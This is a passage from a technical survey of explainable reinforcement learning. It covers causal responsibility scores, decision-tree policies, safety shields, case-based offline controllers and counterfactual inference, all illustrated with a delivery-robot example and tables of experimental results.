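For the load, with two other variables, this bound requires about 1,100 samples for 95% confidence that the estimated score is within 0.05 of the true one. With only three inputs, checking every contingency would be quicker. The estimation error matters if an explanation names only the "main" causes. In tests on Lunar Lander, the simulated rocket landing, the estimated scores soon came close to the exact ones, but the order of the causes stayed wrong for longer because many scores were nearly equal.

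### Comparison with Shapley values

Many tools for explaining neural networks score inputs by their Shapley values, the averages that Mahmud and colleagues apply to hidden features. Nashed and colleagues show that the expected MeanRESP score for a single feature is a modified Shapley value that leaves out contingencies that fail condition (b) and gives less weight to those that change more variables. As a result, a feature's responsibility score is never higher than its Shapley value.

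To see how much this matters, they compared the scores for 60 states in each of four problems: simulated highway driving, Lunar Lander, a taxi task and blackjack. They calculated MeanRESP with both versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The table gives the average correlation between the scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Highway | Lunar Lander | Taxi | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
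| Original and updated definitions | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Original definition and Shapley | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Updated definition and Shapley | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

For the taxi, the original definition agreed more closely with Shapley values than with the revised definition. The choice between two formal definitions of a cause can thus affect an explanation as much as the choice between a causal method and an attribution method. The lists of top causes differed by roughly 10% to 20% on average. No one knows the correct scores for these problems, so the comparison can't establish which method is better. But because the results depend on the definition, a claim that the policy acted because of a particular feature is incomplete unless it names the definition used.

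### Two user studies

Nashed and colleagues tested their explanations in two online studies, each with about 200 participants. Participants in both studies watched short clips of a simulated car on a highway and read explanations of the form "The car changed lanes because...".

In the first study, participants ranked seven explanations of each clip by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four came from the causal method, one each based on features of the current state, future states, rewards and transition probabilities. The other three came from earlier methods that use current features, rewards or probabilities without formally testing for causation. Participants preferred the causal version for each of these three kinds of information, but they also ranked explanations based on current features from an earlier method above causal explanations based on rewards or probabilities.

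The researchers think people preferred the causal explanations because of their relevance. An earlier method's only explanation for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car would have hit something there within about two seconds and that the right lane was empty. The causal explanation is better, but it is also longer and more specific, and people might have preferred it for those reasons even if it had been false. Every explanation also used the word "because", including those from methods that are not claimed to find causes.

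The second study used only causal explanations. It told half the participants that they were passengers with no control over the car, and the other half that they were drivers who could signal at any time that they wanted to take over. Participants rated how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. The two groups gave significantly different ratings to explanations that mentioned future states, but not to the other three kinds. Ratings of trust and understanding were fairly closely correlated (0.68). Participants did not have to predict the car's next move or spot a wrong explanation, so the studies don't show whether greater trust came with a more accurate picture of the policy.

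## Can a policy be built so that each action carries its reason?

Searching for the facts that forced a neural network's action soon becomes impractical as the network grows. Designers can avoid this search by building a policy that produces a reason with each action. Some write the policy as a decision tree, some add a shield that blocks risky actions, and some have the policy compare the present case with recorded ones. The reason shows how the policy picked the action, but showing that the action was good requires a separate proof.

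### Policies written as decision trees

A decision tree applies one test at a time to the state. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which specifies the action. For the robot's rule with three inputs, the tree can test the battery first. If the battery is low, the robot takes the short route. If not, the tree tests the load and then the floor, and the robot takes the short route only if the load is light and the floor is dry.

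The test results on the path to a leaf are a sufficient explanation of the action, because every state with the same results reaches the same leaf. The explanation may still contain facts it doesn't need. For example, a tree might test the floor, then the load, then the battery. If the floor is dry, the load heavy and the battery low, the path contains all three facts, even if the low battery alone determines the action. Removing the unnecessary facts takes little computation. A program can search the tree and drop a fact if the remaining facts rule out every leaf with a different action.

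A rule can be easy to read and still be a bad rule. For example, a decision tree that makes a stuck robot force its way through is as easy to read as one that makes it call for help, but forcing through gives an expected reward from the stuck state that is 25 lower.

An early way to obtain a good tree was to copy a neural network that already performed well. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this with a program called VIPER, described in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. The program records the states the network visits and the actions it takes, and fits a tree to them. A tree that makes mistakes will reach states the network never visited. The program therefore runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to the enlarged set, repeating these steps several times.

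VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. The weight of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values:

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

For the robot, the weight is $7 - 6 = 1$ at the junction and $-20 - (-45) = 25$ in the stuck state. If the tree is too small to copy both decisions, it should copy the call for help, unless the robot gets stuck very rarely.

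The tree divides the states into regions with one action each, and a verifier can examine these regions one by one. For example, it can test whether a small change in the input could alter the action by measuring the distance to the nearest region with a different action. Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree for a toy version of the video game Pong never loses, and that another keeps a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They also proved a robustness property for a tree that plays a variant of Atari Pong from a symbolic description of the screen. In each case, the tree performed as well as the network. These proofs cover only the tree, not the network, so they are useful only if the tree controls the system.

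### Giving up a little reward for a smaller tree

VIPER doesn't let the designer decide in advance how much reward the tree may lose. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, present a tool that does. It starts from an MDP instead of a network and returns a tree whose value satisfies

$$|V_{\text{tree}}(s_0) - V^*(s_0)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\varepsilon$ is the loss the designer will accept.

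The guarantee applies only to the starting state. The delivery robot's optimal policy needs a tree with three nodes, one that tests whether the robot is stuck and a leaf for each answer. If the operator accepts a loss of 1.25, a single "short route" leaf is enough. When a leaf's action isn't available, the tool chooses an available one at random, so a stuck robot would call for help half the time and force its way through otherwise. Its expected reward from there is −32.5, which makes the short route worth $9 - 3.25 = 5.75$. The loss at the junction is within the limit, but a robot that gets stuck can expect 12.5 less than it would under the optimal policy.

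To find small trees, the tool uses the model checker Storm to compute an optimal policy, then drops the states where the choice hardly matters. These include states the policy never reaches, states from which every choice leads to the same later state, and states where even the worst behaviour would lower the chance of success by less than $\varepsilon$. The tool also drops states where every action is equally good, provided that each has some chance of bringing the goal closer. This condition, which comes from the ranking functions of Chatterjee and colleagues, prevents the policy from waiting forever. Kinská and colleagues prove that any tree that agrees with the remaining decisions stays within the limit.

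The tool then tries simplifications that could break the limit. It merges states that mostly share an action, and it replaces tests with leaves where this loses the least value. Storm recalculates the value of each simplified tree, and the tool keeps only trees that lose no more than $\varepsilon$.

Kinská and colleagues tested 38 benchmark models, most of them with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They regard a tree as explainable if it has at most 15 nodes. The tool found such trees for 15 models when it allowed no loss, for 28 when it allowed a loss of up to one millionth, and for 30 when it allowed up to 0.01, which is one percentage point if the objective is a probability of success. Part of the jump from 15 to 28 comes from rounding errors. With no loss allowed, the tool failed on several models because Storm's supposedly optimal policy was very slightly suboptimal.

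| Problem | Nodes in the earlier tool's exact tree | Nodes in the new tool's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Robot crossing a hillside | 33 | 21 with no loss, 5 with a loss of at most 0.001 |
| Two stations sharing a communication line | 125 | 5 with a loss of at most 0.000001, 3 with at most 0.01 |
| Five processes competing for a resource | 171,373 | 1 |
| Ten processes passing tokens until one is left | 1,317 | None needed |

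The five-node tree for the hillside sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the far edge and then down. The robot slides south one time in ten, so climbing first carries a small risk, which the optimal policy avoids, of sliding into an obstacle. Most engineers would probably accept a loss of 0.001 for a rule they can remember.

For the communication line, the five-node tree includes a rule for collisions between messages, but the three-node tree omits it because collisions have too little effect on the expected time. An engineer couldn't learn from the smaller tree how the policy handles a collision, and people often ask about rare events.

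The tool needs no tree for the ten processes because every schedule leads to a single token with probability 1. The objective therefore cannot explain why the policy activated one process before another.

The path through one of these trees explains the action, and the bound limits the loss measured from the start state, but neither shows that the action was best in the state where the robot took it. The bound is easier to check than the optimality of an unknown policy. Once a tree fixes the actions, the MDP has no choices left, and a certificate for values can confirm the value the tree achieves.

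### Shields

Such trees require a policy that someone can write down compactly. A shield leaves the policy unchanged and gives it a list of permitted actions at each step. Researchers originally developed shields for systems that react continuously to their surroundings, and adapted them to reinforcement learning in 2018. A designer supplies a safety rule and an MDP that covers whatever matters for safety, which can be much smaller than a full model of the task.

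Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state as the probability of breaking the rule within $h$ steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold $\theta$. A state is safe if the shield permits every action there, and critical if it permits only some. A state is dangerous if the agent has not yet broken the rule but every action's risk exceeds the threshold, in which case the shield permits only the least risky action. A state is unsafe if the agent has already broken the rule.

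Suppose the rule is that the delivery robot must not damage itself in a failed attempt to force its way through, and the threshold is 0.075. Forcing its way through has a risk of 0.5, so the shield blocks it and a stuck robot has to call for help. The short route has no risk, because a stuck robot can still call for help, so both routes are open. For a badly trained robot that would otherwise force its way through, the shield raises the value of the short route from 4.5 to 7. If the rule were instead that the robot must never get stuck, the short route would have a risk of 0.1, so the shield would block it and the best expected reward would fall from 7 to 6. How much a shield lowers the best expected reward, if at all, therefore depends on the rule.

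The guarantee is strongest when the threshold is zero and the number of steps is unlimited. If an action has zero risk, every state it can lead to also has zero risk, and each of those states has at least one zero-risk action. The shield permits only such actions, so in the model, an agent that starts in a zero-risk state can never break the rule. This holds for any policy, including a neural network that is still learning. Limiting the number of steps weakens the guarantee, because an action may have zero risk within the limit but lead to a violation soon after it.

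With a threshold above zero, the guarantee covers only single decisions, and the risks can add up. Suppose the robot passes ten junctions in a row, and at each one the short route carries a 5% risk of damage and the long route none. A shield with a threshold of 0.075 permits the short route every time, because it calculates the risk as if the robot will take the long route at every later junction. A robot that always takes the short route has a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of being damaged, so the threshold does not limit the risk of the whole trip.

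### Explaining what the shield blocked

A shield is normally a table that lists the permitted actions for every state, which is hardly easier to read than a neural network. Rieder and colleagues replace it with explanations at three levels of detail. A decision tree learned in advance sorts all states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. If someone asks about a particular state, the program builds another tree that shows which actions the shield permits in states of that kind. If the person also asks why the shield blocked an action, the program lists the most likely ways that action could lead to a violation.

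In one of their examples, a car approaches an obstacle. The tree for states classifies the situation as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The tree for actions permits only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. The detailed explanation shows that if the car kept its speed, it would hit the obstacle within the next two steps even if it then braked.

The detailed explanation is almost a certificate. Each sequence of events starts with the blocked action, continues with the actions the program calculates to be safest and ends in a violation. The program adds sequences until their total probability exceeds the threshold, and a reader can check the total by multiplying and adding. But the sequences can't prove that no safer continuation exists. Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and a faulty program rates forcing its way through as the safest action for a stuck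 robot. It would block the short route and show that the robot gets stuck with probability 0.1 and then damages itself with probability 0.5, for a total of 0.05. The arithmetic is right, but the shield should have permitted the route because the robot could call for help. A full check needs a certificate that the risk is above the threshold under every continuation.

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway with two or three lanes, where the car's speed was either fixed or adjustable, and on an aircraft that must follow the centreline of a taxiway. The threshold was zero in all these tests. The table gives the number of entries in the shield's table and the number of nodes in each tree, which is an average for the tree for actions.

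| Problem | Shield as a table | Shield as one tree | Tree for states | Tree for actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, adjustable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, adjustable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiway, two versions | 1,105 and 1,107 | 39 and 37 | 21 and 33 | 6 and 5 |

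Splitting the explanation helps most in the largest problem, where a reader of both trees sees about 100 nodes instead of 555. In the smallest problem, the single tree was already short enough. Someone with a question about one state benefits less than these counts suggest, because they would follow a single path even in the large tree. The small trees also depend on the designer choosing useful tests, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. In a third set of experiments, an agent crossed a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Computing the shield took at most about 15 seconds on average, including for a 50 by 50 grid, and learning the trees took about two seconds. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study for later.

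These explanations concern what the policy was not allowed to do. If the shield permits only one action, its explanation is also a sufficient explanation of what the robot did. If it permits two, the network chooses between them, and the shield does not explain that choice. If the model used in the calculation is wrong, the shield can also permit an action that is dangerous in the real world.

### Decisions that cite recorded cases

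In medicine, people often justify a treatment by pointing to earlier patients with similar conditions who did well on it. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) presents the Accountable Offline Controller, a policy that works this way. It learns from a fixed set of past decisions, without trying new actions, and supports each action with a few of those decisions.

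Raw records are hard to compare because their histories differ in length and content. A neural network therefore turns each combination of observation, history and action into a short list of numbers, $b$. Sun and colleagues call this a belief, but it isn't a probability distribution over states like the belief in a POMDP. The final layer of the network is a linear function $l$ that predicts the outcome $v$ from $b$. If the present case is a weighted average of recorded cases, with weights $w^c$ that are never negative and add up to 1, then linearity gives

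$$b_t = \sum_c w^c b^c \quad\Rightarrow\quad l(b_t) = \sum_c w^c\, l(b^c) \approx \sum_c w^c v^c.$$

The predicted outcome is then an average of recorded outcomes with the same weights. Sun and colleagues write the last step as an equality, but it holds only if the network reproduces the recorded outcomes exactly.

Suppose the robot can measure how crowded the short route is, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. On one recorded run the route was empty and the robot delivered, for a reward of 10. On another the route was full, and the robot got stuck and called for help, for a reward of −20. Today the measurement is 0.1. Today's case is therefore 0.9 of the first run plus 0.1 of the second, and the predicted reward is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 7$. If the records support a value of 6 for the long route, the robot takes the short one, and its operator can cite both recorded runs as the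 reason.

If a case lies outside the range of the records, the controller uses the nearest average it can form. The distance between the two, called the residual, limits the difference in the prediction:

$$|l(\hat b) - l(b_t)| \le \|l\| \times \text{residual}$$

Here $\hat b$ is the nearest average and $\|l\|$ is the steepest rate at which the prediction can change, which is 30 in the example. If the emptiest recorded route had a crowding of 0.2, today's residual would be 0.1 and the prediction could be off by 3. The prediction would in fact be 4 instead of 7, and the robot would take the long route. The bound only covers the difference between two predictions by the same network, so it doesn't limit how wrong the network's predictions can be.

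The present case can be a weighted average of many different sets of records. If $b$ has $d$ numbers, the controller looks for a set of at most $d+1$ records whose convex hull (the region of all their weighted averages) contains the case and has the smallest volume. Such a set exists if the case lies within the hull of the whole dataset. The weights are unique because the controller can leave out any redundant record, and without redundant records two different lists of weights can't produce the same average.

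The set may not be unique. If two runs had a crowding of exactly 0.1, and one ended in a delivery and the other in a call for help, either run alone would match today's case perfectly. The first would support a prediction of 10 and the second a prediction of −20, so an operator could justify either route by choosing which run to present. Finding the smallest region exactly is also slow, so the program searches only nearby records and may not report the smallest set.

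### What the controller gains and loses

Sun and colleagues tested the controller on balancing a simulated pendulum. In half of the recorded data, the pendulum responded to the motor in reverse, so the controller had to work out from recent events which way the pendulum would respond. The table shows average scores over eight repetitions, where higher is better.

| Method | 100,000 recorded steps | 300,000 | 600,000 |
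|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable Offline Controller | −1.39 | −1.25 | −0.6 |
| Planning with a learned model | −1.5 | −1.34 | −1.41 |
| Reinforcement learning without a model | −4.1 | −11.95 | −15.27 |
| Imitation of recorded actions | −422.77 | −225.32 | −126.74 |
| Copying the nearest record | −557.07 | −690.49 | −512.71 |

Giving a reason for each action did not reduce performance here. The fairest comparison is with planning, which did about as well on the two smaller datasets. The method without a model was a standard algorithm for agents that can keep collecting data, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such algorithms do poorly with fixed records.

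The controller depends heavily on good support for its actions. At each step it samples 100 actions and discards those with the largest residuals. It scored −1.25 when it kept half of them, −503 when it kept 90%, and −853 when it kept them all. It also failed when it could draw on too few records, scoring −510 when it searched the 10 nearest, compared with −1.25 for the 20 nearest. Shortening the explanations to make them easier to read could therefore make the policy fail.

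Sun and colleagues also recorded four experts, each of whom could cross only part of a maze, and gave the controller a task that none of them had completed. It succeeded in 92 of 100 runs by following one expert for the first half and another for the second, and the supporting records show where it switched. When the researchers included four copies of the records from one expert who used the upper gate, the controller went that way in 76 runs instead of 42. When they kept only a quarter of that expert's records, it did so in 17. An operator can therefore adapt the policy to new guidelines by adding or removing records, without retraining it. But duplicate records add no evidence, so a checker needs to see the whole collection and how it was assembled, as well as the few records cited for an action.

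The last test used hospital records of more than 6,000 patients, and the decision was whether to give oxygen. These records contained no rewards, so the controller averaged the doctors' decisions instead of the outcomes. It predicted the decisions about as accurately as a neural network. It could also flag unusual patients, because their supporting cases included some who received oxygen and some who didn't. The cases nearest to such a patient may all have had the same treatment, in which case they would give no warning. In this version, the reason shows that doctors treated similar patients this way, but not whether the treatment helped them.

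Even when the records include outcomes, they may be misleading about what an action does. If an operator used the short route only on quiet days and the records don't include traffic, that route will look better than it is. The controller would cite real deliveries and average them correctly, but still send the robot into heavy traffic.

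## Would another action have led to a better outcome?

A record of a delivery robot's past runs can show how often a route worked, but after a failed run, people usually want to know whether the robot would have delivered the parcel that time if it had taken another route.

### Replaying a run with different actions

Counterfactual inference keeps the values of the unobserved random input $U_t$ that fit what happened, changes the action and runs the equation $S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)$ again. For a single time step, the result is a counterfactual transition probability:

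$$\tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a) = P\big(f(s,a,U_t) = s' \,\big|\, f(s_t,a_t,U_t) = s_{t+1}\big)$$

This is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ would have led to $s'$, given that the actual action $a_t$ in the actual state $s_t$ led to $s_{t+1}$. The states $s$ and $s_t$ can differ because an earlier change may have put the agent in a different state. If $s = s_t$ and $a = a_t$, the outcome is certain to be $s_{t+1}$.

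Suppose the delivery robot took the short route, got stuck, tried to force its way through and failed, for a reward of −100. In a replay, the short route leads to the stuck state again, and forcing a way through fails again. Calling for help would have given a reward of −20, and taking the long route a reward of 6. Both rewards are certain because neither alternative involves chance.

### Finding the few changes that would have helped most

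A long run has a huge number of alternative action sequences, and most differ from what happened in so many ways that a reader would learn little from them. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) therefore looks for the best alternative that changes at most $k$ actions. Even with this limit, a run of 20 steps with ten possible actions at each step has about 850,000 alternatives for $k = 3$.

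A fixed list of changes is not enough, because the states that would have followed the first change are uncertain. The method instead finds a counterfactual policy, which chooses each action from the time, the state the process would have reached and the number of changes already made. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest average reward obtainable from state $s$ in the last $r$ of $T$ steps with at most $c$ changes. It is the larger of two quantities:

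$$\text{keep the action:}\quad R(s,a_{T-r}) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_{T-r}(s' \mid s,a_{T-r})\,h(s',r-1,c)$$

$$\text{change it:}\quad \max_{a \ne a_{T-r}} \Big\{R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_{T-r}(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big\}$$

The program starts with the last step and works backwards. Suppose the robot that lost 100 is allowed one change. If it keeps to the short route, it reaches the stuck state with the change still available, and calling for help there gives −20. Switching to the long route at the junction gives 6, so the program recommends that change. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, the running time is proportional to $n^2mTk$.

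Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that no policy with at most $k$ changes has a higher average counterfactual outcome than the one their method finds. The proof concerns the average, although they describe their explanations as optimal on every possible realization of the counterfactual dynamics. The limit of $k$ changes holds in every realization. For a few of the patients in their data, the optimal policy had a small chance of leading to a worse outcome than the one observed.

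The data came from a clinical trial of treatments for depression and covered 73 patients who attended between 10 and 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was one of five levels of severity, taken from a questionnaire, and the action was one of eleven session themes. Lower severity earned a higher reward. The program could recommend a theme only at levels of severity where a therapist had used it.

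With up to three changes, most patients would have improved only slightly. For a fifth of patients, the average outcome rose by more than 3%. For one patient it rose by 9.5%, with the changes clustered at three sessions. The first was when the patient's depression began to worsen after a partial recovery. The policy replaced sessions on questioning habitual thoughts with sessions on planning rewarding activities. A psychologist who had worked on the trial called this sensible, because questioning habitual thoughts is very hard when symptoms are severe. Her judgement supports the advice as general practice, but nobody can observe whether it would have helped this patient.

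Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that, in retrospect, most therapists' choices were almost optimal. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a therapist's choice of theme is unrelated to a patient's prospects once the severity score is taken into account. If therapists planned activities mainly with patients who were about to improve anyway, the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the theme. The conclusion also depends on how the model links the outcomes of different actions, which cannot be determined from any data.

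### Why the transition probabilities do not settle the answer

Call the short route A, and suppose there is another route, B, that delivers with probability 0.8. The robot took A, which delivers with probability 0.9, and failed. Whether B would have worked depends on how often the two routes fail on the same day. There are four kinds of day:

| Kind of day | Route A | Route B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
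| Both routes work | Delivers | Delivers | $0.8 - x$ |
| Only A works | Delivers | Fails | $0.1 + x$ |
| Only B works | Fails | Delivers | $x$ |
| Neither works | Fails | Fails | $0.1 - x$ |

If route A delivers with probability 0.9 and route B with probability 0.8, the probability $x$ that A would fail and B would deliver can be anything from 0 to 0.1. Given that A failed, the chance that B would have delivered is $x/0.1$, which can therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

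The value of $x$ depends on what causes the routes to fail. If ice causes all the failures, and any ice bad enough to block A also blocks B, then $x$ is 0 and B would have failed too. If the routes fail for unrelated reasons, $x$ is 0.08 and B would have delivered with probability 0.8. If the only obstacle is a lorry that parks on A one day in ten and on B two other days in ten, $x$ is 0.1 and B would certainly have worked.

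More deliveries would not help distinguish the stories, because each run uses only one route. Averages do not help either. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proves that averaging a policy's counterfactual rewards over the observed runs gives that policy's expected reward. In the example, B's counterfactual success rate, averaged over all the days the robot took A, is 0.8 for every $x$. A causal model can therefore predict the average perfectly and still be wrong about what B would have done on every day that A failed.

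With more than two outcomes, some compatible models give strange answers. Oberst and Sontag describe an action that leads to four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an alternative that changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. To simulate either action, a program can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths and see where a random number falls. Suppose the original action led to the second outcome. If the segments are in numerical order, the alternative would have led to the third outcome, even though it makes that outcome less likely and leaves the second one as likely as before. Swapping the last two segments preserves all the probabilities but changes the answer to the fourth outcome.

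### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with an assumption called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome $i$ occurred. Let $p_i$ be its probability under the actual action and $p'_i$ its probability under the alternative, with the same notation for any other outcome $j$. Stability requires that

$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{the alternative would not have led to } j.$$

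The outcome can change from $i$ to $j$ only if switching actions multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. In the four-outcome example, this rules out the third outcome but allows the fourth. Switching from route A to route B doubles the probability of failure and multiplies the probability of delivery by about 0.89. Under stability, after a failure on A, B would therefore certainly have failed too, although B delivers eight times in ten.

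The usual model with this property is the Gumbel-max model. It gives each possible next state a score and selects the state with the highest score:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\,\big\{\log P(S_t,A_t,s) + G_s\big\}$$

The random numbers $G_s$ follow the Gumbel distribution, which a program can sample as $-\log(-\log u)$ with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1. With this distribution, each state is selected with exactly its transition probability, so the model can reproduce any MDP with finitely many states. To compute a counterfactual, the program draws random numbers consistent with what happened and reuses them with the other action's probabilities. Since A failed, the random number for failure must have exceeded the one for delivery by more than $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Route B fails whenever this difference exceeds $\log 4$, or about 1.4, so B would have failed as well.

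The main argument for stability is that it matches intuition. If another action would only have made the observed outcome more likely, that outcome should still have occurred. With two actions and two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, an assumption that epidemiologists already use. For a treatment that raises the survival rate, monotonicity means that the treatment kills no patient who would have survived without it. But some treatments save many patients and kill a few, so the assumption can be false even when it sounds reasonable. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test stability. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) calls it "an axiomatic requirement", which makes clear that it is assumed but gives no reason to believe that it holds for a particular street or patient.

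Stability alone is not enough reason to use the Gumbel-max model. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model that satisfied stability and could represent every discrete distribution, but later researchers found alternatives. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) acknowledges this and defends the choice as simple, well understood and widely used. It adds that the Gumbel-max model is the only possible one under a Thurstone assumption, roughly that each outcome has a score with its own independent noise and the outcome with the highest score occurs. This assumption naturally describes a shopper choosing between products, but it is harder to see why it should describe a blocked road, where the outcomes are "stuck" and "delivered".

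Lorberbom, Johnson, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, propose choosing the model by a measurable criterion, such as the variance of estimated treatment effects. They train a family of models that includes Gumbel-max and obtain estimates with lower variance. This makes the estimates more consistent but no more likely to be true. The best justification for choosing a model would be knowledge of the mechanism, such as evidence that ice causes the failures and affects B at least as badly as A.

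With two outcomes, stability always gives the lowest chance, among all compatible models, that another action would have prevented a failure. Assuming stability would therefore help an operator defend a decision, and someone harmed by the decision would have grounds to challenge that assumption. The therapy study used the Gumbel-max model with five levels of severity, so the result does not carry over exactly. Stability still favours the outcome that occurred, however, so the small improvements may partly reflect the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations "crucially depends" on the model.

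Oberst and Sontag use counterfactuals more modestly, to select cases for an expert to review. They simulated the treatment of 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and trained a new policy on records that omitted glucose levels and diabetes status. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the original one, but it did worse in the simulator. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one of these patients, the counterfactual was misleading, but it led the reviewer to the flaw: the full record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

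### Bounds that hold in every compatible model

Instead of choosing one causal model, an investigator can report the whole range of answers. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate this range for an MDP with known probabilities. They start from a general method in which each value $u$ of the random input is a complete list of what every action would do in every state. The four kinds of day are such lists for the two routes. The unknowns are the probabilities $\theta_u$ of the lists, and the method finds the smallest and largest values of

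$$\tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{1}{P(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})} \sum_{\substack{u:\ f(s_t,a_t,u)=s_{t+1} \\ \text{and } f(s,a,u)=s'}} \theta_u$$

subject to two conditions. The $\theta_u$ must be non-negative and add up to 1, and for every state, action and next state, the lists that contain this transition must have a total probability equal to the one in the MDP.

This is a linear program, but an enormous one. An MDP with ten states and two actions has $10^{20}$ lists. Lally and colleagues prove that nobody has to solve it, because the answer depends on only a few of the MDP's probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability of the transition that occurred and $q$ the ordinary probability of the transition in question. If no further assumptions are made, then for any state and action other than the actual pair,

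$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{q-(1-p)}{p}\Big) \ \le\ \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a)\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \frac{q}{p}\Big).$$

A checker can confirm these bounds with a pocket calculator. Each bound is exact, meaning that some compatible model reaches it. Rare accidents are the hardest to explain because the bounds often rule nothing out. If the observed outcome had a probability of 0.1, the range runs from 0 to 1 for every $q$ between 0.1 and 0.9.

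Such wide ranges are of little use, especially over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability. The second, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, differs from the assumption used in epidemiology and has two parts:

- The outcome that occurred is at least as likely in the counterfactual as its ordinary probability under the other action.
- An outcome that could have occurred but did not is at most as likely as its ordinary probability.

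They justify the second assumption with a three-state example. The actual transition could have led to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it led to state 1. The question is what would have happened from a different starting point, which leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6. States 0 and 2 were equally likely in the actual transition and neither occurred, so the observation seems to give no reason to favour one over the other. The Gumbel-max model nevertheless shifts the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Without assumptions, each probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and stability does not narrow that range. Under monotonicity, neither probability can rise above its original value of 0.4 or 0.6, and since they must add up to 1, both stay the same.

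In the example of the two routes, monotonicity by itself limits B's chance of success after A has failed to at most 0.8. This allows the story with unrelated causes but excludes the one with the lorry. In medicine, one drug's failure can be evidence that another would have worked, for example when an antibiotic fails because the infection is viral. Both assumptions would then lead to the wrong conclusion. Lally and colleagues therefore also give formulas that don't use them, for cases where an expert considers them implausible.

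| What happened | Question | No assumptions | Both assumptions | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed | Would B have delivered? | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B failed | Would A have delivered? | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 |

The second row is still a range because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the transition that occurred. If they also applied it to the outcomes that could have occurred instead, the range would shrink to the single value 0.5.

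In Lally and colleagues' experiments, the assumptions narrowed the ranges only slightly on average. The largest effect was in a navigation task with very unreliable moves, where the average width fell from 0.646 to 0.552. They take these small reductions as a sign that the assumptions do not exclude too many models. But the averages probably understate the effect of stability, because they leave out transitions with an upper bound of 0, including those that stability rules out. In the first row of the table, stability reduces the range to a single number.

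The ranges for all transitions form an interval MDP. Lally and colleagues use it to compute the policy with the best worst-case reward. They tested this method on two grid-navigation tasks (one with two levels of reliability), sepsis treatment and an aircraft problem. The table shows the worst-case reward, averaged over 100 observed runs, for this robust policy and for the policy that is best under the Gumbel-max model.

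| Problem | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, reliable moves | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, unreliable moves | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy always does at least as well in this comparison because it maximizes the quantity in the table. The experiment shows how large the difference is. For sepsis, a policy that looks best under one causal model may do very badly under another that fits the same data. However, when moves are unreliable, the robust policy often repeats the observed actions because it cannot guarantee an improvement. This caution can also mean a worse average result, as on one sepsis run that ended badly, where the Gumbel-max policy had the better average. Calculating the bounds was 4 to 251 times faster than estimating the Gumbel-max probabilities by sampling.

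### When the probabilities are estimates too

These bounds assume that the MDP's probabilities are exact, but in practice people usually have to estimate them from data. The therapy records, for example, contain on average at most about 25 transitions per combination of severity and theme. In a later paper, Lally and colleagues extended the bounds to interval MDPs, so that they cover every set of probabilities within the intervals as well as every causal model compatible with each set.

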